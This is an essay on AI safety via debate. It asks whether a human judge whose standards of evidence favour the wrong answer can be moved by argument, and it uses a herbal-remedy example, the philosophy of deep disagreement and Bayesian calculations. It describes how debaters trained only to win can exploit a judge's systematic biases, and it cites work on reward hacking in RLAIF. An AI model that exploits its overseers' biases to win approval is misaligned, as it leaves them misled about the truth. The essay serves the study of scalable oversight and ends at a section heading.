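# Can argument change a judge's mind across conceptual frameworks? The evidence and what it means for AI debate

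## What AI debate asks of a human judge

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot find, or even check, on their own. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge reliably unaided.

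Debate is meant to address a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method developers use to train AI models. People score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they cannot, RLHF trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A second AI system could help by pointing out flaws that a person would miss, but its criticism might be wrong too, and someone would then have to point that out. In a debate, the AI systems continue this exchange until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

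### How a debate works

The basic version has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training adjusts both debaters to win more often.

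Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer, Bali wins. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, so the judge relies on each side having picked its strongest available move. Partway through, the judge would have given the wrong verdict, which is why the exchange has to continue until neither debater expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

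In this original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. If an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and training debaters to win should make them honest.

A recent example of the training step is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which one Google DeepMind model wrote both solutions to mathematics problems and critiques arguing that the solutions were wrong. A smaller model, which the training left unchanged, acted as judge and voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest, so six votes for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The reward did not depend on the true answer, so the debaters learned whatever moved this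 judge. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure how well the training had worked.

### Why the central claim is partly about the judge

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies should expect to lose to an equally skilled opponent, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

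The claim about lies depends on the judge, because a refutation only counts if it works on the person deciding, and a lie that loses with one judge may win with another. Michael and colleagues write that a debater cannot get away with claims the opponent can refute "in the eyes of the judge." *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which formally models debate as a game, likewise suggests viewing the judge as setting the terms of the game, including the payoffs, rather than as another player.

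A correct refutation does not always change a judge's decision. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) closely examines 12 debates on logic puzzles in which an AI judge chose the wrong side. In 11 of them the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. Those errors came from weak reasoning, which better judges may avoid. But a judge can also reason competently from a starting point that favors the wrong answer, and it is much less clear that skill helps with that.

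### Frameworks and the case of the remedy

Irving and colleagues also tried debate informally with a photograph of a cat or a dog that only the debaters could see. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won by pressing the liar into claims about smaller and smaller regions until a single pixel could settle the dispute. This strategy depends on the debaters and the judge agreeing about what a pixel proves.

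People often disagree about what counts as a good reason. A person's framework is the set of background beliefs, concepts and standards of evidence they use to decide this. Philosophers call a disagreement "deep" when it arises because two people's frameworks clash, not because one of them lacks a fact or has made a mistake in reasoning.

Suppose two debaters argue over whether a herbal remedy relieves back pain, and in fact it does not. The judge trusts personal experience over clinical trials. They took the remedy and felt better, and so did two friends. The correct debater's best evidence is a set of trials in which patients who took the remedy did no better than patients who took a dummy pill. The opponent can persuade the judge without disputing the trials, by saying that trials measure average effects and that the judge knows what helped their own back.

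The correct debater can reply that back pain often eases without treatment, which is why researchers compare groups of patients. That probably ends the debate if the judge already accepts trials. This judge doesn't, so the debaters must then argue about which kind of evidence to trust, and they can't settle that by revealing a fact the judge can check directly, such as a pixel in an image.

Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument will work if a debater "opens with a false statement that the human already believes," and note that the opponent's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. They also suggest that some good arguments will rely on methods of reasoning unfamiliar to the judge. A debater would then have to convince the judge that the method is sound, "which might prove to be impossible."

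The correct debater could still win by finding an argument that the judge's own standards support. For example, the judge may have kept a pain diary showing that the pain eased a week before the first dose. If the diary changes the judge's mind about the remedy, this is belief change within a framework, because the judge is relying on personal experience and not on the trials.

Alternatively, the judge might accept that the remedy fails even though their standards supported the opposite conclusion. They concede this case because of the ten trials and the opponent's weak reply, but still think that experience is generally the better guide. If asked about a different remedy next week, they would start from experience again.

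The most far-reaching result would be a change in the judge's standards of evidence. For example, the judge might come to see that feeling better after a treatment is poor evidence that it worked, and give trials more weight from then on. This and the grudging concession both count as belief change across frameworks, because in each case the judge accepts something their starting framework gave them reason to reject.

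All three produce the same verdict, so an experimenter would have to ask the judge something else afterward to tell them apart. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) take a step in this direction in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Some of their judges read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim under the same general topic. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might read a debate about US policy in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. A correct answer suggests that the general belief has shifted, and not just the specific one, but it does not show any change in what the judge counts as evidence.

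The difference matters a good deal in training, where the judge (or a model that imitates the judge) decides many debates, but hardly at all for a single verdict. If the judge's standards don't change, the debater with the testimonials has an advantage every time a similar question comes up. An honest debater can adapt by looking for diaries instead of trials, but only if such diaries exist. Debaters also have little room to teach the judge a new standard during a debate, since Carro and colleagues gave each of them three turns of at most 100 words.

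A dispute over values, unlike one over whether the remedy works, may have no answer that is independent of the judge. An example is whether a public health service should pay for a remedy that only comforts patients. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect some disagreements of this kind to survive even if everyone had full information, unlimited time to think, and help in noticing their own biases. They want an AI system to recognize such a disagreement and either choose an action that is reasonable on any of the competing views or leave the matter for more human deliberation. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that people can plausibly settle on common norms for truthfulness, but their values differ, and a debater needs to know whose values are at stake to know which arguments are relevant. Experimenters also have no way to score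 a judge on a question with no agreed answer.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers usually measure what debate adds by comparing it with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. The experimenters choose the consultant's answer at random, so it is wrong half the time, and the judge knows the consultant may be arguing for the wrong answer. In the original study, the consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, which kept the total amount of argument equal.

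Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, one person evaluates one expert they cannot fully trust. Consultants argue for right and wrong answers equally often, which makes the results easy to interpret, since a judge who guesses or believes every consultant will be right about 50 percent of the time.

An opponent helps the judge mainly by exposing evidence the other side leaves out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explains that a judge in consultancy who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. A consultant who favors the remedy would leave out the trials, but an opponent in a debate would bring them up.

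That advantage is real, but our remedy judge, who has heard about the trials and discounts them, needs a different one. The early evidence in favor of debate has little bearing on such a judge, because the experiments removed prior opinions almost entirely. Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about short stories they had not read, and found them more accurate with debate than with consultancy (84 percent against 74 percent). In 91 percent of the debates, the judge began within five points of 50/50. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) identified this gap and recruited judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19 to start filling it.

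Consultancy has been criticised as a baseline because its adviser is wrong half the time, whereas real AI systems are not, and people who use them know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore prefer open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it would have chosen itself. Deferring to the adviser is then often sensible, so open consultancy is a harder baseline for any oversight method to beat. It also creates a new source of bias, since a judge who expects the system to be right may stop looking for signs that it is wrong.

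### The case for experiments on people

Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that machine learning research alone could not establish whether debate works. Debaters learn only to win, so the judge determines what kind of debater the training produces. A judge who drops a bias when someone points it out will reward debaters for pointing it out, while a judge who welcomes confirmation of the bias will reward debaters for confirming it. On this view, debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, and there may be a threshold of ability above which it corrects errors and below which it makes them worse. Irving and Askell called this an intuition, did not know which side of the threshold people are on, and allowed that the threshold might differ from question to question. That last point seems right to me for the remedy judge, who could be excellent at assessing a contract dispute and poor at assessing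 medicine.

Irving and Askell proposed running debates with people in all three roles, because AI systems in 2019 could not hold a debate in ordinary language. AI systems can now, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, but the questions about the judge are still open. Irving and Askell wanted each experiment to test whether the winning strategy, for a given task and judge, is an honest one. Honest debaters might beat unpracticed liars and still lose to good ones, so a fair test needs debaters who are skilled at deception.

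Irving and Askell also listed what a good test question requires. The experimenters must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The full argument should be too long to fit in the debate, and the judge must be able to check some facts. They added an optional criterion, that the task should probe a known bias. This criterion matters most for studying frameworks, because a test can meet all the others with judges who have no opinion to overcome.

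In one of their own informal trials, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science in front of a lay judge, who picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. Two debates prove very little, but a debater who cannot see a simple misunderstanding is unlikely to notice that the judge distrusts a whole category of evidence.

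Irving and Askell sketched a research program to study how well people judge without training, whether training helps, and whether good judges can be told apart from bad ones. They also wanted to learn whether judging skill carries over between subjects, which kinds of question and styles of debate people handle best, and whether groups do better than individuals. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe work at OpenAI later in 2019 that followed from this call. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, credits Irving and Askell with inspiring the problems on human error in its current research agenda, *Cognitive Science*. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues have since renewed the argument and list biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles.

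Much of this newer work focuses on systematic judge error, meaning mistakes that judges share and repeat. These mistakes don't cancel out over many verdicts as random ones tend to, and training rewards debaters for exploiting them. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that the institute's own analysis of debate and Anthropic's research agenda both describe such errors as a weakness. A shared distrust of clinical trials would be one such error, because it would bias every verdict about a remedy in the same direction.

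## Can argument settle a disagreement about frameworks?

The judge in the herbal remedy case distrusts clinical trials, so the correct debater has to win an argument about which evidence to trust. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether anyone can win such an argument by giving reasons. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin, 2005; first published in 1985) concludes that nobody can. Most of the later literature replies to that essay, and the replies conflict partly because they use "resolving" a disagreement in different senses.

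### Why argument might run out

Fogelin starts with two people running errands. One wants to pick up the fish last so that it stays fresh. The other wants to go to the grocery store last because the ice cream will melt. They can give their reasons in a few words because both know the local roads and want fresh fish and frozen ice cream. Fogelin calls an exchange "normal" when people share such a broad background and also agree on how to settle disputes. For example, two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look the number up in a record book.

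The argument then runs as follows:

1. To argue with someone is to offer grounds that they should find compelling.
2. Grounds can be compelling only against a background of beliefs, preferences and procedures that both people accept.
3. In a deep disagreement, the two people's basic principles clash, so they lack the background they would need.
4. Argument therefore cannot resolve a deep disagreement.

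A disagreement can be heated or last for years without being deep. A stubborn person ignores a reason they would accept in another case, and an impartial observer could point this out. In a deep disagreement, both people may be unbiased, consistent and careful. The remedy judge fits this description if they discount all trials, including those of treatments they dislike.

Fogelin argues that the two sides cannot easily settle their disagreement by stating their basic principles and arguing about those, because each principle is part of a whole way of thinking. For example, someone who holds that a fetus is a person may believe this because of a view about the soul, which depends on revelation, tradition and faith. In Fogelin's other main example, affirmative action quotas, both sides can accept the same history and statistics and still disagree, because one side thinks only individuals can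 have moral claims and the other thinks groups can have them too.

Fogelin writes that as the context becomes less normal, argument becomes impossible "to that extent," which suggests a matter of degree. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, therefore suggests a practical reading, in which two people find it harder to argue the less they share, until they can't do it in practice. This reading fits poorly with Fogelin's closing statement that some disagreements are beyond rational resolution "by their nature," but it is more useful for debate because a judge has limited time.

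An example from Turner and Wright's *Revisiting Deep Disagreement* (2005) shows how much unstated knowledge a short argument can depend on. Some students find a professor's office empty. One of them has just seen the professor in class and notices that the coffee on the desk is steaming, so they conclude that the professor will be back soon. They can do this because they already know that coffee cools, that cups do not appear on desks by themselves, and many other such things. A better argument would not be enough for someone who lacked most of this knowledge, because they would need an education.

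Most people are in that position when they hear the argument that all living things share an ancestor from two or three billion years ago. It draws on biochemistry, mutation rates and the fossil record, so they can accept it on authority but cannot assess it without long study. These people only lack knowledge. According to Turner and Wright, cases are harder when the two sides also dispute what counts as understanding the subject, and neither concedes any advantage to the other.

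### Hinge propositions

Fogelin credits the main idea to *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes on knowledge and doubt. Wittgenstein observed that people can question some things only because they hold others fixed. He compared the fixed propositions to hinges, and philosophers now call them hinge propositions. Standard examples are that one has hands and that the Earth is round. A historian checking the date of a treaty takes for granted that the Earth existed at the time, and couldn't check anything without that assumption.

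Wittgenstein also imagined people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. We could give them reasons to change, but Wittgenstein doubted that reasons would be enough to convince them: "At the end of reasons comes persuasion." Fogelin took this persuasion to be something other than rational argument.

The disagreements that matter for debate probably don't involve hinges in this strict sense. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, objects that Wittgenstein was writing about claims it makes no sense to deny, such as "I have two hands". The claims in Fogelin's examples are open to reasonable doubt. The remedy judge's trust in personal experience is too, since people argue about how far to rely on experience in medicine and understand one another when they do.

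As Melchior (2024) explains in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, some philosophers who accept hinges think people are rationally entitled to trust them, while others place hinges outside rational assessment altogether. Duncan Pritchard holds the latter view but still thinks two people can shift some hinges indirectly, by finding beliefs they share and using these to change the wider set of beliefs around the hinge.

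### Building shared ground along the way

Lugg rejects the premise that people must share a background before they can resolve a disagreement, and argues that people mostly reach shared beliefs by arguing. They need a starting point, but it does not fix where they end up. Each side can show strengths in its own view that the other had missed, expose weaknesses in the other's view, and revise its own when it finds problems. On quotas, the two sides might find arguments that do not depend on whether groups have rights, or negotiate a position both can accept for now. Lugg thought the quota debate was already moving in this direction, but offered no evidence beyond a general impression.

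*Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements* (Davson-Galle, 1992) tests this proposal by working through the activities on Lugg's list, one of which is disentangling ideas. Suppose Jill argues that people should not be equal before the law because some are smart and some are not. Jack replies that she has confused equal ability with equal rights. If Jill already recognizes the difference, or Jack can demonstrate it from how she uses the word "equal" elsewhere, then he is relying on something they share. But if nothing Jill believes supports the distinction, Jack can only put her in a position to see it.

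Davson-Galle compares this last step to opening a blind so that someone can see it is raining, and also to religious conversion and the paradigm shifts in science that the historian Thomas Kuhn described. In each case the person comes to agree, but not because of an argument. Turner and Wright object to Lugg on similar grounds. They say that when two people share too little, they first have to change the background, and that calling this "argument" exaggerates what argument can do.

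These objections weaken Lugg's claim about argument more than they weaken the prospects for debate. A debater can show the judge something instead of arguing, by quoting a document or asking the judge to try a calculation, and the verdict will be just as correct. But a debater with the wrong answer can also win agreement without giving reasons, and the opponent then has no reasoning to refute.

Lugg also agreed that nobody could settle the quota dispute at the time, but expected that reason would help resolve it later. That optimism concerns a longer period than a debate, where the judge has to decide by the end.

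### Does suspending judgment count as a resolution?

Feldman avoids Fogelin's conclusion by allowing that people can resolve a disagreement without settling who is right. In an example from *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), two people disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955. Each finds support in a trustworthy reference book, and the books conflict. Until they learn more, both should suspend judgment. That would resolve their disagreement, because they would no longer believe different things, even though the issue of who won would remain unresolved.

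Feldman thinks the same applies to basic principles. A person's evidence either supports the claim that groups have moral standing, counts against it, or is neutral, and each case has a rational response. A disagreement is rationally resolvable if some way of presenting the arguments and evidence ought to bring the two people to the same attitude. This is true even if they wouldn't actually respond that way, so one person's stubbornness does not make a disagreement rationally irresolvable.

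Feldman responds to the objection that people with different frameworks can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He says they can then discuss what counts as evidence for what. If neither side can show whether trials or experience is the better guide, the remedy judge should suspend judgment about which to trust, and therefore about the remedy.

Henderson answers that this is too thin a sense of "resolution," using a model from the philosopher Isaac Levi. One person is certain of a claim, *h*, and another is certain that *h* is false. When they discover the disagreement, both drop their belief. They now agree only on "*h* or not *h*," which contains no information about *h*. They could have done this before exchanging any arguments. Henderson calls an argument productive if it increases the relevant common ground. A substantial resolution requires common ground on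 everything important to the issue, and Henderson takes Fogelin to be asking whether argument can achieve that.

Feldman's partial defense is that learning your view depends on a poorly supported principle is itself a kind of progress, and Henderson accepts this. But suspending judgment is a poor answer when one side is clearly right, as in Melchior's example of a scientist and a creationist who disagree about the age of the Earth. It would be strange to call that dispute rationally resolved because the scientist had stopped believing the evidence.

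Patterson (2014), in *The Methodological Usefulness of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Fogelin counts an issue as resolved only when one side wins, although people also argue to coordinate with each other. That is a fair point about ordinary life, but AI debate needs a winner, so Henderson's demanding sense is the one that matters. A judge who moves from confidence in the wrong answer to 50/50 has improved, and no longer favors the incorrect debater because of an old bias. But under the vote-sharing reward that Kenton and colleagues used, a 50/50 verdict gives both debaters the same reward whichever is right, so training on such verdicts would not push them toward honesty.

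### Reasoning that changes a concept

Two people measuring a table can disagree about its length because one misread the ruler or because they differ over what to use as a ruler. Godden and Brenner (2010), in *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*, liken deep disagreements to the second kind of dispute. In a deep disagreement, the two people use a concept in ways that overlap but do not fully match. For instance, the remedy judge may say that a treatment "works" if people feel better after taking it, while the correct debater means that people do better with it than they would have without it.

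Godden and Brenner agree with Fogelin that evidence cannot settle a dispute about frameworks in the usual way, because the two sides have not agreed on what counts as evidence. They criticize Feldman for assuming that a proper standard for weighing the evidence already exists. But they think a person can be rationally persuaded to adopt a new concept.

Their clearest example comes from the childhood of the philosopher John Wisdom, who thought that 3 × 0 should be 3 because multiplying a number by nothing ought to leave it unchanged. His tutor pointed out that 3 × 3 is three threes, 3 × 2 is two threes and 3 × 1 is one three, so 3 × 0 should be zero threes, which is 0. The tutor used an analogy to show how the rule fits the rest of arithmetic, without relying on a new fact or a teacher's authority. Godden and Brenner imagine the ancient Pythagoreans, who recognized only whole numbers and fractions,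 reasoning in a similar way about whether the square root of 2 is a number. They say that someone who refuses to extend a concept like this may be rigid or unimaginative but is not mistaken.

*On the Pragmatics of Deep Disagreement* also traces deep disagreements to differences in concepts. Wee (2025), in *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning*, applies the idea to disputes over vaccines, treating them as disagreements about the concept of evidence. Disputes of this kind are very close to the remedy judge's case.

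The multiplication lesson shows that reasoning can change a concept, but the conditions were favorable. Wisdom was there to learn arithmetic and already accepted the pattern up to 3 × 1. Wisdom and the tutor both argued by analogy, and Wisdom's analogy led to the wrong answer. The tutor's was better because it fitted the system Wisdom was trying to master. A debate judge may have no such system in mind, so a misleading analogy could seem as good as a sound one.

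Godden and Brenner also consider Vesel Memedi's suggestion that the two sides of a deep disagreement could address an impartial third party. They reply that this person might clarify the dispute but would have no additional means of settling it. AI debate does have a third party, the judge, but the problem usually comes from the judge's own framework. Two AI debaters might agree completely about clinical trials, with one defending the remedy only because it was assigned that side, so the difference in frameworks that matters is between the correct debater and the judge.

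### The argument from inside

A debater can sometimes make progress without closing that gap. Davson-Galle points out that you can persuade someone from inside their own framework by drawing an unwelcome consequence from premises they accept, even if you reject those premises yourself. You both need to share only the logic that connects the premises to the consequence.

Suppose the remedy judge has a neighbor who swears by copper bracelets. The correct debater could say:

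1. You hold that if people feel better after a treatment, the treatment worked.
2. Your neighbor put on a copper bracelet and felt better.
3. By your own rule, the bracelet worked.
4. But you are sure that copper bracelets do nothing.

The judge cannot consistently keep both the rule and their opinion of bracelets. The debater has not mentioned clinical trials, so the judge's distrust of them does not help the opponent. If the judge responds by giving up the rule, the debater has changed the judge's mind across frameworks.

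The method works only if the judge's beliefs conflict somewhere and the debater knows enough about the judge to find the conflict. The judge must also follow the reasoning and then give up the right belief. Lugg notes that logic does not determine whether to accept a conclusion or reject a premise. The remedy judge might decide that copper bracelets work after all. Or they might restrict the rule to their own experience, although the debater could then point out that the judge had relied on reports from two friends.

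If a framework is consistent, a debater has no way to argue someone out of it. Davson-Galle describes two people who share almost all their moral principles and agree that intuition is how to discover them, but whose intuitions differ on whether eating meat is acceptable. Neither has contradicted themselves, and they have no other method for settling the question. The example also suggests that a disagreement over a single proposition can be deep, without the clash of whole systems that Fogelin describes.

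A framework can also support itself. In Michael Lynch's account of deep disagreement, which Melchior discusses, people can defend their most basic principles about evidence only by relying on those same principles. For example, someone might trust their memory because, as far as they remember, it has always been accurate. That reasoning is circular but not contradictory, so someone arguing from within the framework would have to find a conflict elsewhere in it.

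The argument from inside does not inherently favor the truth either. A judge who rightly trusts clinical trials might wrongly believe that trials once supported a treatment the judge knows to be useless. A debater arguing for the remedy could use that mistake to undermine the judge's trust in trials. The debater who is right would then have to notice the mistake and correct it.

### Are there any real cases?

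Fogelin's own examples, the abortion and quota debates, are open to challenge. Lugg observes that people on opposite sides of these debates do argue with each other, some very well. Melchior adds that they can plausibly appeal to more basic shared moral principles. Many recent writers prefer examples such as a dispute between a creationist and a scientist, or between a conspiracy theorist and someone who rejects the theory.

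Even these examples may not be about evidence. Godden and Brenner, following Turner and Wright, suggest that supporters of intelligent design may be using the vocabulary of design to express a spiritual commitment, while some of their opponents use the vocabulary of evolution to express a secular outlook. If so, a better argument about fossils would not address what either group cares about.

Philosophers also disagree about how to define deep disagreement. Some define it as disagreement about hinge propositions, and others as disagreement about basic principles of evidence. Lynch, who is in the second group, requires that the two people share a goal but trust different methods, which can produce incompatible beliefs. They must also share no further principle that would settle the matter, and neither can be able to defend their own principle without circular reasoning. These conditions make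 a deep disagreement irresolvable largely by definition, and Chris Ranalli has criticized Lynch for this.

Melchior proposes dropping the notion of deep disagreement. Fogelin introduced it as a technical term, so there is no everyday concept to test competing definitions against, as there is for "knowledge" or "truth." The rival theories may describe different kinds of disagreement. Melchior would study each kind separately and develop a theory of rationally irresolvable disagreement.

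This is a strong objection to the search for a single correct definition, but it matters little for AI debate, because the remedy judge discounts trials whatever philosophers call the resulting dispute. A more practical difficulty is that the people involved may not know in advance whether argument will work. Godden and Brenner report D. M. Adams's view that the only way to find out is to proceed as if it will. They also report Chris Campolo's warning that people who treat a deep disagreement as an ordinary one may succeed by luck and wrongly credit their reasoning.

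### What each position predicts about a judge

These philosophers mostly asked what argument can achieve between people who reason well. To turn their views into predictions, we must assume that the remedy judge reads the debate carefully and responds to the reasons in it. The predictions then differ on both the verdict and how the judge handles a later question about another remedy.

| Position | Verdict in the debate | Later question about another remedy |
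|---|---|---|
| Fogelin | The judge still favors the remedy, or changes sides because of something other than argument. | The judge still trusts experience over trials. |
| Lugg | One short debate may change little, but the judge may move gradually over many exchanges. | Trials may gain weight after repeated debates. |
| Feldman | The judge rejects the remedy if the debate shows that trials are the better guide, and goes to 50/50 if it gives no reason to prefer either standard. | The judge applies the same conclusion about trials and experience. |
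| Godden and Brenner | The judge rejects the remedy if persuaded to adopt a new idea of what it means for a treatment to work. | The judge asks what would have happened without the treatment. |
| Davson-Galle | The judge can change sides without accepting trials, if the debater finds a conflict in the judge's beliefs. | The answer depends on which belief the judge gave up. |

If judges who had distrusted trials began to rely on them in new cases after reading only reasons, that would be strong evidence against Fogelin's view. Fogelin could reply that any disagreement settled by argument was never deep. To rule out that reply, an experimenter would need to establish before the debate what each judge counts as evidence and whether the two sides share any standard that could settle the question.

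## How background beliefs change the force of the same evidence

The remedy judge can distrust clinical trials without making a reasoning error, and probability theory shows how much that distrust disadvantages the correct debater. The main tool is Bayes' rule, which specifies how confident a person should be in a claim after learning something new. Real judges do not follow it exactly, but it shows how far evidence should shift the confidence of someone with given background beliefs.

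### Bayes' rule and trust in the source

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A judge who thinks a claim is true with probability 0.8 gives it odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

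People usually hear about evidence from someone else, so the ratio also depends on how far they trust the source. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, handle this by treating a source as either reliable or unreliable and averaging over the two possibilities:

P(report if the claim is true) = P(report if true and source reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report if true and source unreliable) × P(unreliable)

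The same calculation gives the probability of the report if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Two people can therefore agree on what a reliable source would say and still disagree about how strongly a report supports the claim.

Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people reason roughly this way. They gave 97 school students short dialogues in which, for example, one person argued that a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener should be. Stronger evidence and a better source both raised the ratings, and the two together raised them by more than their separate effects would predict. That fits the formula, in which trust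 multiplies the effect of evidence. The students were judging for someone else, but a second experiment, in which 120 undergraduates reported their own beliefs about an energy drink, supported the same pattern. Still, the topics in the first experiment included the release date of a games console, and people are unlikely to hold beliefs about that or an energy drink as firmly as the remedy judge holds theirs.

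### Two judges and one trial

Suppose two judges each think the herbal remedy works with probability 0.8. One trusts clinical trials with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. They agree on how trials behave:

- If trials are trustworthy, they report "no effect" with probability 0.1 when a remedy works and 0.9 when it does not.
- If trials are untrustworthy, they report "no effect" with probability 0.9 either way, perhaps because the researchers look down on herbal medicine.

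The correct debater now quotes a trial that found no effect. For the trusting judge, the probability of this report if the remedy works is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the remedy does not work, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2, which cuts the judge's odds that the remedy works from 4 to 0.8, a probability of 0.44. The table gives the same steps for both judges and two results explained below.

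| | Judge who trusts trials | Judge who distrusts trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in trials at the start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the report if the remedy works | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the report if it does not | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Belief in the remedy after one report | 0.44 | 0.785 |
| Trust in trials after one report | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Lowest belief that any number of reports can produce | 0.29 | 0.783 |

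Both judges have followed Bayes' rule perfectly, but the trusting judge now leans against the remedy and votes for the correct debater, while the distrustful judge has barely moved and votes for the opponent.

The report also lowers each judge's trust in trials. The distrustful judge thinks the remedy probably works, so they expect a trustworthy trial to find that it does. For this judge, the probability of a "no effect" report is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 if the trial is trustworthy and 0.9 if it isn't. The report is therefore evidence that trials are untrustworthy, and the judge's trust falls from 0.10 to about 0.03.

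The correct debater has lost this debate and made the next one slightly harder. If the judge then considers a different remedy, again starting at 0.8, a trial that finds no effect will lower their probability only to 0.795.

### Why more trials may not help

Quoting more trials will never bring this judge below 0.783. A long run of "no effect" reports rules out only the possibility that trials are trustworthy and the remedy works. It cannot separate the other possibilities, because trustworthy trials of a useless remedy and untrustworthy trials of any remedy produce "no effect" equally often.

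The likelihood ratio for the whole run therefore cannot fall below the probability that trials are untrustworthy. The distrustful judge puts that probability at 0.9, so the odds cannot fall below 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, a probability of 0.783. Even the trusting judge's probability cannot fall below 0.29. Hahn and colleagues describe the same leveling off, in which increasingly strong evidence from a fully reliable source pushes belief toward certainty, but evidence from a partly trusted source moves belief only up to a limit.

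The limit depends on why the judge distrusts trials. This judge thinks bad trials are biased toward "no effect." Suppose the judge instead thought bad trials were careless and reported "no effect" half the time, whatever the truth. Ten such reports in a row would be very unlikely to come from careless trials, so they would lower the judge's probability from 0.8 to about 0.09. A debater deciding whether to quote another trial needs to know which kind of distrust the judge has.

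The limit also applies only to sources the judge trusts or distrusts as a group, so a pain diary the judge kept themselves could still change their mind.

### Raising trust with evidence the judge accepts

The correct debater could start by building the judge's trust in trials. Suppose the judge is certain, from years of taking a particular painkiller for headaches, that it works, and the debater cites a trial that found the same. A trustworthy trial would find this with probability 0.9, and a trial biased toward "no effect" would find it with probability 0.1. The judge's odds that trials are trustworthy therefore rise ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1.

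If the debater does this again with another treatment that the judge knows to work, the odds rise to 9 to 1, so the judge now trusts trials with probability 0.9. The original report about the remedy then takes the judge to 0.44, compared with 0.69 if the debater had given only one of the two examples.

The judge's beliefs changed across frameworks. The judge used personal experience to check trials and came to rely on trials more, much as Lugg thought people could build shared ground by arguing. The change should also carry over to later cases. The judge's trust in trials is 0.72 even after the unwelcome report about the remedy.

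The debater has to choose examples carefully. A trial showing that copper bracelets do nothing would not raise this judge's trust, although the judge agrees with the result, because a biased trial would have reported it too. The opponent can also use examples to lower trust. A single trial that failed to detect the painkiller's effect would lower the trusting judge's trust from 0.9 to 0.5, and the report about the remedy would then leave that judge at 0.69. If trials are reliable, the correct debater should have more good examples, but a short debate may have room for only one or two from each side.

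The order of the evidence makes no difference to an ideal judge, who reaches 0.44 whether the painkiller trials or the remedy trial comes first. Any benefit from a debate protocol that establishes trust first must therefore come from ways in which real judges differ from ideal ones.

### When the same evidence pushes people apart

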